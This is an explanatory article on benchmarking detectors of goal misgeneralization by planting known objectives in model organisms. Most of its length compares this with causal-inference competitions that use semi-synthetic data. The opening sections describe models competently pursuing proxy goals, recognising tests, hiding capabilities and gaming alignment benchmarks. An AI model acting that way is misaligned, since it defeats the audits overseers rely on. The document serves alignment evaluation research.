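# Planting known ground truth to benchmark detection of goal misgeneralization

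## What is goal misgeneralization, and why plant a known answer to test detectors?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine learning model keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training reward was correct. Such a model can behave well throughout training because the goal it learned earns the same reward there as the intended goal. AI developers and outside evaluators have methods for finding such faults before a model is widely used, but nobody knows how often those methods miss, because nobody knows which ordinary models have learned the wrong goal. One way to test the methods is to train a known wrong goal into a model, give the model to investigators who do not know the goal, and count how often they find it. Statisticians who study cause and effect have a similar problem, since they often don't know the true effect of a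 treatment, and they test their methods by adding invented treatment effects to real data.

Much of the early work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally defined goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their account, it occurs when an agent trained on a reward R still acts capably in a changed environment but scores badly because it appears to optimize a different reward R'. They trained one agent to collect a coin in a video game that always placed the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and competently went to the end of the level.

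"Reach the right-hand end" is a proxy objective, meaning a goal that earned the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere.

### Neither a loss of skill nor a bad reward

Models often fail in new situations, mostly because they can no longer do anything sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a single agent to show how this differs from competently pursuing the wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. In training, a partner bot often visited them in the correct order, so the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and kept collecting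 penalties, even though it could observe them.

The agent that skilfully followed the bad partner scored well below zero, while an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence risks accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

The other neighbouring failure is specification gaming, where the designers wrote a reward function that rewards something they did not want. In the sphere task, the agent was rewarded only for correct visits. The distinction is a little less sharp than it sounds, since a training set in which the coin never moves could also be called a design mistake. But that mistake lies in the choice of training situations. Every reward the agent received was correct, so a developer who checked the training records for misplaced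 rewards would find none.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly than Langosco and colleagues do. They drop the requirement of reinforcement learning but add that the model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do so. One of their cases involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which the model asks the user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Each example had exactly two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question first.

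Their definition requires only that the model's behaviour fit some goal other than the intended one. The model does not need to have an internal representation of a goal, or any "desire" to pursue it. An inspection of the network's internals may therefore have no goal to find.

### Why good behaviour in training proves so little

Write τ for a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, and R(τ) for the total reward it earns. Suppose that R and R' give the same number at every step that can occur in training. Then for every training trajectory

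R(τ) = R'(τ),

and every possible strategy has the same average score under both rewards. The training algorithm receives only the numbers. Run it once with R and once with R', from the same random starting point, and it produces the same model both times. So there is no fact about the training run that could make the result a pursuer of R rather than of R'.

Someone watching the finished model in the training environment is no better off. Langosco and colleagues treat the inference from behaviour to goal as a problem in probability: start with a prior belief P(R) about which goals are likely, and update it by how well each goal predicts the observed trajectory. A common choice is to make a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that high-reward behaviour is exponentially more likely. If R and R' agree on every training trajectory, they predict each one equally well, the predictions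 cancel, and

P(R | τ) / P(R' | τ) = P(R) / P(R').

If the intended goal and a proxy produce the same behavior in training, watching a million episodes doesn't change the odds of which one the model learned. Those odds depend entirely on prior beliefs about the goals that networks tend to learn, and here the theory is not reassuring. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective, because they may depend on simpler features or be rewarded more often along the way. Shah and colleagues add that when two versions of a model both do well in training but differ afterwards, which one the developers get depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the random initial values of the network's parameters.

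Real cases are messier than exact agreement between R and R'. Langosco and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with the intended objective in training and diverge from it later. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earned reward for apples, lost it when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly every step. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields when it could have been gathering apples. Training never rewarded picking up a shield, so the data contained the information that separates the two goals, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well enough for the difference not to matter. A careful observer might therefore find traces of a proxy in training behaviour, even though a high training score is no evidence against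 one.

### What an empty report is worth

Suppose an auditor, meaning a person or AI agent who investigates a model for undesired objectives, examines a new model and reports nothing. Either the model is fine or the auditor missed the fault. How much the report should reassure anyone depends on the auditor's sensitivity s, the share of faulty models in which the auditor finds the fault. If p is the chance, before the audit, that the model has a wrong goal, and the auditor never raises false alarms, then the chance that it has one despite the empty report is

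p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If p is 20%, a number chosen only for illustration, the same empty report lowers the risk to about 2% when the auditor's sensitivity is 90% and to about 15% when it is 30%. When the sensitivity is zero, the risk stays at 20%.

To estimate s, researchers have to run the auditor on models whose faults are already known. Few natural cases are on record, and those were recorded because some method caught them, so they overstate how well methods detect faults in general. Researchers therefore use planted objectives, which are proxy objectives or other behaviours they deliberately train into a model. This gives them the ground truth, the correct answer against which to score a method. They call a model with a planted fault a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease. A test also needs clean controls, which are comparison models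 with similar training and nothing planted, because an auditor who accuses every model has perfect sensitivity.

Companies that build the largest models face this problem now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" in the company's most capable models as very unlikely. (Misalignment is the broader term, covering unintended goals and behaviour whatever their cause.) Anthropic bases this partly on its view that its alignment assessment would probably have found such a fault. It also draws on experience with deliberately adversarial training, but concludes from this only that the fault is "somewhat unlikely". Among other limitations, it notes that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, may be more common than it believes.

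METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In the notation above, they were willing to estimate a low danger but not a high s. Their review was fairly light and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is a judgement about the evidence, not a measurement of the miss rate. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report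 on sabotage risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed chiefly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, and thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment.

Other sources describe the same gap. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and accepts that each falls short somewhere. "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it," OpenAI writes. Progress in auditing has to be measured too, and without cases where the answer is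 known, nobody can say whether this year's auditing method is better than last year's.

### The same shortage in causal inference

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, policies and other interventions. It defines these effects using potential outcomes. For one patient, let Y(1) be her blood pressure next month if she takes a drug, and Y(0) her blood pressure if she does not. The drug's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). The doctor can record only Y(1) if she takes the drug and only Y(0) if she does not, so one term of the subtraction is always missing.

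Karavani, El-Hay and colleagues (2019), in *Comment*, a short article on competitions in the field, credit Holland (1986) with naming this "the fundamental problem of causal inference". They point out that if the comparative effect is unobservable, it is unclear how to score estimates of it. Randomized trials avoid the problem for average effects, because random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. But many methods in the field are meant for data without random assignment, where doctors may have given the drug to the sicker patients, and such data contain nothing to check an estimate against.

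The remedy was to simulate the outcomes. An organizer who generates both Y(1) and Y(0) by her own rule knows every effect exactly, so she can hide one outcome per patient and ask statisticians to recover the difference. Organizers of a 2016 competition added simulated outcomes to real background data, producing what is called semi-synthetic data. Karavani and colleagues, who entered that competition and its successor and helped organize the next, value simulation because an organizer can gradually change one feature of the data-generating process (the rules that produce the simulated treatments and outcomes) and see where each method starts to fail. They also warn that simulations are only as good as the assumptions behind them.

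In both fields, ordinary data don't contain the answer needed for scoring, so researchers build cases around an answer they chose. The score holds for those cases, but extending it to the cases they care about requires a further argument.

Unlike a patient, who cannot both take the drug and not take it, a model can be copied and run with the coin on the right and again with the coin on the left. Anyone with access can therefore observe any output, including the equivalent of Y(0). But the auditor doesn't know which inputs would make R and R' favour different behaviour, or which goal lies behind the behaviour those inputs reveal. The number of possible inputs is enormous, since prompts of only twenty words, from a vocabulary of ten thousand, already number 10 to the power of 80. Someone who suspected the coin agent of heading for the right-hand end would know to move the coin, but the auditor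 does not yet have that suspicion and is trying to arrive at it. Behaviour on a revealing input can also still fit several goals, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to rule out that their agent was heading for a wall.

Planted objectives matter most for checking negative findings, an asymmetry that has no counterpart in medicine. When an auditor finds an input that reveals bad behaviour, others can rerun the model on it and see the same behaviour, so a positive finding about behaviour can often be checked without a planted answer. Evaluation awareness complicates this, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it than in real use. A negative finding gives others no such input to rerun, so the only way to learn how far to trust it is to count how often auditors miss a fault that someone knows is there.

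A planted objective is also less certain than a planted causal effect. The organizer of a causal competition adds the effect to the data arithmetically, so it is sure to be there. Researchers who plant an objective can only train the model towards it, so they have to check afterwards that the model learned what they intended.

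## How did causal inference competitions build data with known effects?

Adding a known effect to a dataset takes one line of arithmetic, but making that effect as difficult to recover as a real one is harder. Suppose a doctor has 100 healthy and 100 sick patients, and gives a drug to 20 of the healthy ones and 80 of the sick ones. Without the drug, a healthy patient would score 10 on a wellbeing measure and a sick patient 6. The planted effect is that the drug adds 2 points to the score of anyone who takes it.

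| | Healthy | Sick | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20 patients at 12 | 80 patients at 8 | 8.8 |
| Untreated | 80 patients at 10 | 20 patients at 6 | 9.2 |

An analyst who compares the two averages gets 8.8 − 9.2 = −0.4, so a drug that helps every patient appears to do slight harm. The cause is confounding, because sickness both made treatment more likely and lowered the score. The treated group would have scored lower than the untreated group whether both got the drug or neither did. Comparing healthy patients with healthy patients and sick with sick gives the correct effect of 2 in both cases (12 − 10 and 8 − 6).

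That repair needs a record of who was sick. Without one, the analyst would have no like-for-like comparison to make, and no warning that −0.4 was wrong. Statisticians therefore usually assume ignorability: among people with the same recorded background variables (covariates), who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with it or without it. Write Z = 1 for treatment, Z = 0 for no treatment and X for the covariates. The assumption is then

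Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ Z | X,

where ⊥ means "independent of" and the bar means "given".

The correction also needs overlap, 0 < Pr(Z = 1 | X) < 1, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. Statisticians call the probability of treatment given X the propensity score, and here it is 0.2 for healthy patients and 0.8 for sick ones. If the doctor had treated all 100 sick patients, the analyst would have had to guess from the healthy patients how sick patients would score without treatment.

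Most adjustment methods use the propensity score, a model of the outcome, or both. An analyst using the propensity score can count each untreated healthy patient 0.2/0.8 = ¼ times and each untreated sick patient 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, so that the untreated group has the same mix of health as the treated group. The untreated group's average is then (80 × ¼ × 10 + 20 × 4 × 6)/100 = 6.8. The treated group's average is 8.8, so the estimated effect is 8.8 − 6.8 = 2. Alternatively, she can fit a response surface, which gives the expected outcome for any combination of covariates and treatment, and use it to predict each patient's score with and without treatment.

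Either approach is easy with one yes-or-no covariate. With 58 of them, sorting people into groups with identical covariates would take 2^58 groups, about 288 quadrillion, so a method has to approximate. Competitions can show how good the approximation is.

### The 2016 competition

The first large competition, titled "Is Your SATT Where It's At?", accompanied the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. SATT is the sample average treatment effect on the treated, the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the people who received treatment. It can differ from the average over everyone. If the drug above added 1 point for healthy patients and 3 for sick ones, the average effect would be 2 over all 200 patients but 2.6 over the treated. The organizers chose the SATT because most methods can estimate it easily, while a few do not naturally estimate the effect on everyone.

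In *Automated versus Do-It-Yourself Methods for Causal Inference* (2019), Dorie, Hill and colleagues started from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, which followed pregnant women and their children from 1959 to 1974 and recorded more than 6,500 variables on over 55,000 pregnancies. They imagined a study of twins that asked how birth weight affects a child's IQ, and picked the covariates that a researcher might have wanted to adjust for. After they dropped incomplete records, 4,802 records with 58 covariates remained. These records were real, so they had the lopsided distributions and correlations of real data.

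Everything else was simulated. A computer generated a rule for who received treatment (the assignment mechanism) and a rule for the outcomes with and without it (the response surface), then recorded only one outcome per person. Both rules were random sums and products of simple functions of the covariates, such as

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₁)f₄(x₂),

where each piece could be a straight line, a curve or a sudden step. Since treatment depended only on covariates that every contestant received, ignorability held by construction. With real treatment decisions, nobody could have promised that. The organizers also made sure that every treated person had comparable untreated people in the data.

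They then varied the rules with what they called knobs, and announced six of them to contestants.

| Knob | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | Whether covariates acted through straight lines, or also through curves, steps and interactions |
| Percentage treated | A baseline of about 35% or 65% |
| Overlap | Whether people with certain extreme combinations of values could never receive treatment |
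| Alignment | Whether a term in the treatment rule had roughly a 25% or a 75% chance of also entering the outcome rule |
| Heterogeneity | Whether the effect was the same for everyone or varied with about three or six terms of the outcome rule |
| Magnitude | The size of the effect, which had no control of its own and varied as a result of the others |

Alignment is the degree to which the same covariates predict both treatment and outcome. A covariate can bias the estimate only if it influences both, as sickness did above. When alignment is low, many covariates predict one or the other but few predict both, so a method can adjust for covariates that don't bias the estimate. The overlap setting adds untreated people who resemble nobody in the treated group, and a method that relies on them has to extrapolate.

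The knobs could be combined into 216 settings. The organizers kept 77, leaving out trivial or redundant ones such as simple linear models and cases without confounding. They generated 100 datasets for each, or 7,700 in all. In the "black-box" track, contestants submitted a program without seeing the data, and the organizers ran it on every dataset. In the "do-it-yourself" track, analysts received 20 datasets and could analyze each by hand. Each track received 15 submissions.

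### Why the organizers did not compete

Dorie and colleagues designed their competition in response to how statisticians usually test new methods. The inventor of a method typically compares it with two or three rivals on simulations she wrote herself. Even with the best intentions, she knows how to tune her own method better than the others, and she may choose a measure of success that favours it. So the competition separated the people who built the data from the people who supplied the methods. The organizers allowed themselves to enter only a simple linear model, as a baseline, and relied on contestants to implement their own methods competently. This assumes that contestants wanted their methods to do well. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), written a decade later by a team that included two of the organizers, accepts that some people may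 have entered a method to expose its problems.

Contestants knew a good deal about the data, including the knobs, the number of settings and that ignorability held, but not where the covariates came from. According to the contest instructions, which Perrett and colleagues reprint, the organizers would reveal the real study only afterwards. In the preprint of the 2016 results, Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) wrote that they did not want contestants to identify the data readily. Knowledge of pregnancy and child development would have helped little anyway, because the simulated outcomes did not follow real biology. The organizers had considered inventing some science to connect the variables, but then contestants would have had to guess it. Borrowing an existing theory could have given some teams an unfair advantage.

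They also ran no public leaderboard and allowed no repeat submissions. Dorie and colleagues note that feedback between submissions can improve performance but also leads contestants to overfit, tuning their methods to the peculiarities of the test data. A contestant who could submit fifty versions and keep the best might pick one that suited those 7,700 datasets but worked less well on others.

### What the scores showed

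The main measure of accuracy was root mean squared error. For each dataset i, the organizers subtracted the true SATT from the estimate and divided by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the outcome. They then combined the results:

RMSE = √[ (1/7700) Σ ((estimateᵢ − SATTᵢ)/σᵢ)² ].

They also measured coverage, the share of datasets in which a method's 95% uncertainty interval contained the true effect. This share should be about 95%. Coverage means little without the length of the intervals, since an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the true effect, as Shimoni, Yanover and colleagues (2018) point out in *Benchmarking Framework for Performance-Evaluation of Causal Inference Analysis*.

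Most black-box methods were fairly accurate, with errors of about 0.05 standard deviations or less against a median true effect of 0.68. The four original entries that stood out all modelled the response surface flexibly, without fixing its shape in advance. One was BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment and averages the differences. BART did this well without modelling who received treatment. Methods that modelled only the treatment rule flexibly did worse. Among the do-it-yourself entries, two versions of a method that modelled both the treatment rule and the response surface flexibly had the smallest errors, but Dorie and colleagues were reluctant to rank anything on 20 datasets.

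A method's estimates could be close to the truth on average while its intervals badly misstated the uncertainty. BART's 95% intervals contained the truth only about 82% of the time, and nine methods fell below 75%. One accurate ensemble of several prediction algorithms produced intervals averaging 6.1 standard deviations in length, roughly nine times the typical effect.

After announcing the first results, the organizers recombined parts of the best entries. Adding targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which uses the propensity score to adjust an outcome model's estimate, brought BART's coverage close to 95% but made its intervals about 50% longer. Giving BART the estimated propensity score as an extra covariate raised coverage to a little over 90% without lengthening the intervals. Super Learner, an ensemble entered with TMLE, went from about 83% coverage to 92% when its team added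 BART to its library, but BART alone had smaller errors.

These hybrids are weaker evidence than the original entries, because their designers had already seen which methods did well. In *Rejoinder* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2019), the organizers describe further tests by the statistician Nicole Carnegie that soon changed one of the conclusions. She started from a version of BART that already had several of the other improvements. Adding TMLE to it raised coverage only from 91.9% to 92.7%, while the error grew from 0.016 to 0.022 and the interval length from 0.04 to 0.07. Much of TMLE's apparent benefit had come from fixing faults that simpler changes could also fix.

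Several discussants objected that the competition tested methods only under ideal conditions. Dorie and colleagues agreed but replied that several widely used methods had done badly even then. I.i.d. data, no hidden confounders and guaranteed overlap are about the most favorable conditions for a method. Failure under them is stronger evidence against a method than success is in its favor, since an analyst's own data may have none of these advantages.

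### How much of the error could anyone predict?

The organizers hoped to tell researchers which method suits which kind of data. They took the logarithm of the absolute error for 24 methods (the original black-box entries and the later hybrids) on all 7,700 datasets, and divided its variance into four parts:

log |error| = average + method + setting + (method × setting) + realization.

A realization is one of the 100 datasets generated with the same knob positions.

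| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.914 | 37% |
| Settings | 0.130 | 5% |
| Interaction of methods and settings | 0.091 | 4% |
| Realizations | 1.308 | 54% |

The interaction between method and setting was tiny, so good methods were mostly good across settings. It would have been large if one method had won on curved data and another on straight-line data. Dorie and colleagues traced 76% of the variance between methods to listed features of those methods, chiefly whether they fitted a flexible response surface. Fitting one lowered the log error by about 2, which cut the error to roughly one-seventh. The small share of variance due to settings is harder to interpret, because it depends on which settings the organizers chose. They had removed the easiest ones and never included hidden confounding.

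More than half the variation came from differences between datasets generated with identical settings. Some of this comes from taking the logarithm of the errors. If a method's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the natural logarithm of their absolute size has a variance of π²/8, or about 1.23, however accurate the method is, because some estimates land almost exactly on the truth by luck. The observed variance of 1.308 is not far above that, so the large share is not evidence that an undiscovered feature of the data determines which estimates go wrong. But because results varied so much between these datasets, a contest on a single dataset would have rewarded luck.

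The organizers also tried to predict each method's error on each dataset from 25 measurements of the data. The measurements that an ordinary researcher could make rarely explained more than 10% of the variance. Adding "oracle" measurements, which require knowledge of the true rules, raised the share explained from 17% to 47% for the simple linear model and from 3% to 9% for BART. This would make sense if weak methods have systematic faults that show up under recognizable conditions, while the errors of good methods are mostly noise. A researcher can therefore choose a method that does well on average, but she can't tell from her data how far off a particular estimate is. She would have to rely on the uncertainty interval for that, and most methods got their intervals wrong.

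Researchers still use the competition as a test. Perrett and colleagues gave its instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, and had it write 20 programs. Three failed to run. Eight used an existing software package for causal forests, another tree-based method, and had errors similar to those of middle-ranking human entrants. Two others missed the true effects by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Perrett and colleagues chose this test partly because the contestants' code had never been public, which made it less likely that the answers were in the model's training data. This protection is only partial, because the organizers had published the code that generates and scores the datasets.

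### What later competitions changed

The 2017 competition changed the confounding and used only eight of the 58 covariates from 2016. *Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) Data Analysis Challenge 2017* (Hahn, Dorie and Murray, 2019) attributes these covariates to the Infant Health and Development Program, whereas the 2016 paper names the Collaborative Perinatal Project. The competition used 32 data-generating processes, which combined four kinds of random error with high and low levels of effect size, confounding and noise. Each process produced 250 datasets, for 8,000 in total.

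This time, the organizers did not announce the main theme, which they called targeted selection. A person's chance of treatment depended on how she was expected to fare without it, much as the doctor in the opening example favoured patients who would otherwise have scored 6. This is common in medicine, but the randomly assembled rules of 2016 were unlikely to produce it. No method reached 95% coverage. Methods that included an estimated propensity score among the covariates of their outcome model did particularly well. The same change had helped BART the year before.

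One of the three methods that Hahn and colleagues single out for this was Bayesian causal forests, which Hahn and Murray had helped develop. They submitted it themselves after the first results were out. The other two came from contestants who did not know the theme, so the general finding doesn't depend on the organizers' own entry, but that entry's score deserves less weight than a blind entry's. The 2016 rule against organizers entering would have prevented this problem.

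The 2017 answer key also contained a mistake. For one of the four kinds of random error, the organizers had calculated the true effects with the formula for another. They had to discard the results for that group, which made up a quarter of the processes. An error in the code can make the recorded effect wrong, and a contestant with a correct estimate would have scored badly on those datasets.

The 2018 competition put more emphasis on dataset size and missing outcomes. Shimoni and colleagues drew covariates from 100,000 records of births and infant deaths in the United States and made datasets of between 1,000 and 50,000 people. In another set of files, they deleted some outcomes according to a rule that depended on the covariates, as might happen when patients with severe side effects stop coming back. They gave the files meaningless names to discourage contestants from working out which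 ones shared a data-generating process. An online platform handled submissions and scoring. Karavani and colleagues, who helped organize the competition, report that they could not draw meaningful conclusions because too few people took part and too few described their methods. They suspect that having to learn the platform may put some contestants off.

A separate workshop at the same conference gave eight teams a single dataset. Carvalho, Feller and colleagues based it on a real randomized trial of a programme that teaches students that intelligence can grow (*Assessing Treatment Effect Variation in Observational Studies*, 2019). They simulated outcomes for 10,000 students in 76 schools, then created confounding by selectively removing students from the treated group. The true average effect was 0.24, and the teams' estimates were between 0.25 and 0.27. Their intervals were 0.01 to 0.09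 wide, and two did not contain the true value.

The teams agreed much less about which students benefited more. Half found essentially no sign that the effect varied with a school's past achievement, although it did. Seven of the eight reported that it varied with how urban the school was, which was not in the formula for the effect but was correlated with variables that were. Carvalho and colleagues are cautious about calling this an error, because the average effect did differ between urban and rural schools and they had deliberately worded the question vaguely. A planted answer is useful for scoring only if the question has one correct answer.

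The 2019 organizers asked for the average effect on the whole population, not just on the treated. Their page for the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (2019) challenge describes two tracks of 3,200 datasets each. One track had few covariates (for example, 20 for 500 people) and the other had many (for example, 200 for 1,000 people). Outcomes could be yes-or-no or numerical, and some datasets came close to violating overlap. Contestants downloaded the data and ran their own analyses, so they could inspect it, unlike the black-box entrants of 2016.

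By 2022, the conference had replaced "Atlantic" with "American" in its name. The research company Mathematica ran that year's competition with funding from the federal agency that administers Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The datasets resembled evaluations of real attempts to reduce Medicare spending, with four years of costs for patients grouped into about 500 medical practices. Seventeen data-generating processes, one of them similar to a randomized trial, produced 200 datasets each. According to *A General Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Population-Level and Conditional Causal Effects* (2025), which reanalysed the data, the organizers found that tree-based methods again did best, and that intervals derived from a statistical model generally beat those from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. This result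 is better evidence for tree-based methods than another win on the 2016 data would have been, because a different team built the datasets to resemble a different kind of study.

A statistics blog announced that competition in *Welcome to the American Causal Inference Conference 2022 Data Challenge!* (2022). One reader asked in the comments how the organizers could know that the winners hadn't just figured out how the organizers think about manipulating data. Someone replied that the team would probably publish the details after the competition, and that anyone who saw problems could then publish a criticism.

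## Why were those datasets criticised, and what was tried instead?

There was good reason to ask whether the 2022 winners had merely worked out how the organizers think. In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) examined the most popular semi-synthetic dataset in machine learning and found that the form of its simulated outcomes largely determined which methods performed best.

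CATE is the conditional average treatment effect, the expected effect for people with covariates x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

It is harder to estimate than one average for everybody, because the method has to recover a whole function.

### The IHDP case

The dataset takes its covariates from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomized experiment that gave specialist child care to premature infants of low birth weight and found that it raised their cognitive test scores. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill, later one of the organizers of the 2016 competition, turned it into a test of causal methods. She made the two groups differ by dropping the treated children of nonwhite mothers, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children with 25 covariates. She then replaced the real test scores with simulated ones. In the version that became popular, a child's expected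 score is

μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β) without the care, and

μ₁(x) = xβ − ω with it.

Here β is a list of weights, one per covariate, redrawn for every run. Each weight has a 60% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being each of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A is a fixed offset. The computer sets ω in each run so that the average effect on the treated children is exactly 4.

In 2017 Uri Shalit and colleagues used these data to test a neural network called TARNet. Its shared layers process every child's covariates, then two branches predict the outcome with and without treatment. They scored each run by the root mean squared difference between the estimated and true effects. Over 1,000 runs, TARNet's error averaged 0.88, compared with 3.8 for causal forest, a well-established tree-based method.

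Curth and colleagues wanted to know why the gap between TARNet and causal forest was so large. TARNet is a neural network, while causal forest is built from decision trees. TARNet also estimates the effect indirectly, by predicting both outcomes and subtracting one from the other, while causal forest estimates it directly. Either difference could contribute to the gap, and so could the data.

To see what the formulas do, write s for xβ and ignore the offset. The effect is then

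τ = s − ω − eˢ.

When s is close to 0, eˢ is close to 1 + s, so the two outcomes run almost parallel and the effect is nearly the same for everyone. Going from s = 0 to s = 1 lowers the effect by only 0.7, but going from 0 to 4 lowers it by almost 50. The effect is therefore nearly constant in a run that draws few nonzero weights and can vary widely in a run that draws many. Across 100 runs, the standard deviation of the effect among the test children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. In the runs with a large spread, the simulated care did some children enormous harm, which is hard to reconcile with the original trial. As far as Curth and colleagues know, Hill never meant these formulas to mimic a realistic scenario. They were one of several set-ups in her paper, which was mainly about the average effect on the treated.

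A plain average over such runs mostly reflects the extreme ones. Suppose method A has an error of 0.5 in 99 runs and 100 in the last, while method B has an error of 1 in 99 runs and 20 in the last. A is better in 99 of the 100 runs, but its average error is about 1.5, while B's is about 1.2. Similarly, on IHDP, the forest methods beat the neural networks in runs where the effect varied little, but did so much worse in the extreme runs that the average didn't show this advantage.

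The forests' large errors came from the few children with the highest values of s, where the exponential is steepest. A forest predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar children, so it can't extrapolate beyond the outcomes in its training data. TARNet had a further advantage over other neural networks because both formulas contain the same xβ, which its shared layers can learn once for both branches.

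Then Curth and colleagues changed one thing. They kept μ₀ as it was and added it to μ₁, so that the effect became

(μ₁ + μ₀) − μ₀ = xβ − ω,

which is a straight line. This reversed almost all the rankings. Causal forest now did best throughout, the direct methods improved, and the neural networks no longer had a clear advantage over the forests. A direct method can aim at the simple line, whereas an indirect one has to learn two steep curves well enough for its errors to cancel.

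Neither version is the correct one. Simulations in other papers usually have additive effects, which can help direct methods just as the original IHDP formulas helped indirect ones. Curth and colleagues also found similar built-in advantages in part of the 2016 competition data, so the problem is not limited to the exponential in IHDP. Even with i.i.d. sampling and known effects, a comparison is not neutral if the shape of the effect suits one of the methods.

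### Still the standard test

Researchers still use both datasets. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) describe semi-synthetic data as "standard causal benchmarking practice" and use IHDP and 77 datasets from the 2016 competition. In *CausalWrap*, Asiaee, Liang and Yan (2026) call IHDP and a suite modelled on the Atlantic competitions "two standard causal inference benchmarks". *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (November 2026) also includes IHDP. Recent papers tend to add other kinds of data, such as the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients used in *CausalWrap*.

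Melnychuk and colleagues cast further doubt on IHDP by measuring how far the plain difference between the treated and untreated averages lies from the true average effect. The gap is only about 0.02 standard deviations of the outcome on IHDP, compared with about 0.5 in their own simulated data. Someone who ignored confounding would get the average effect on IHDP almost right, so the dataset hardly tests whether a method can correct for confounding in that average.

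IHDP is also a poor benchmark for distinguishing between methods. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Treatment Effect Estimation*, tested a new method only on IHDP and data from the 2016 competition. On new cases from the competition data, the method beat all twelve rivals by a statistically significant margin. On new cases from IHDP, its average error was again the lowest, at 1.28, but the standard deviation was 2.31 and its lead over each rival was not statistically significant.

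Curth and colleagues think IHDP became the standard almost by accident, because an influential paper used it and reviewers then expected later papers to report results on the same data. They worry that this affects which methods researchers develop, as well as how those methods are scored. In medicine, some characteristics predict how a patient will fare regardless of treatment, while others predict who will benefit, and doctors want to know which are which. In IHDP, every covariate that matters affects both the baseline outcome and the treatment effect. A method designed to separate the two kinds of characteristics therefore has no advantage on IHDP, and the attempt will probably lower its score.

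### What the competitions left out

Two years earlier, Karavani and colleagues had made a broader criticism of simulation-based competitions, one that better formulas would not answer.

Their first complaint was that competitions test only one step of an analysis. A researcher normally starts with a question and a database, then decides who would have been eligible for a hypothetical trial of that question, what counts as treatment, which outcome to measure and which covariates to adjust for. In a competition, the organizers make all these choices before anyone else sees the data, so contestants only have to run an estimator. But a mistake at an earlier step can do more damage than a poor choice of estimator.

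The variables also lose their meaning. The 2016 and 2017 organizers hid what the covariates were, and in 2018 the causal structure itself was random. Contestants therefore tend to adjust for every column, which was reasonable in those competitions but can be a mistake elsewhere. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with the same blood pressure after treatment will hide the drug's benefit. An analyst can avoid this by leaving that column out, but only if she knows what it measures.

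Finally, contestants could always count on the assumptions of ignorability, independent patients and a binary treatment. Karavani and colleagues wanted later competitions to include variables that lie between treatment and outcome, several treatments at once, treatments that change over time, and several outcomes with different units. Simulation can supply all of these, and the 2017 and 2018 competitions had begun to do so, but it is much less able to restore the meaning of the variables.

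### Simulated graphs that gave away the answer

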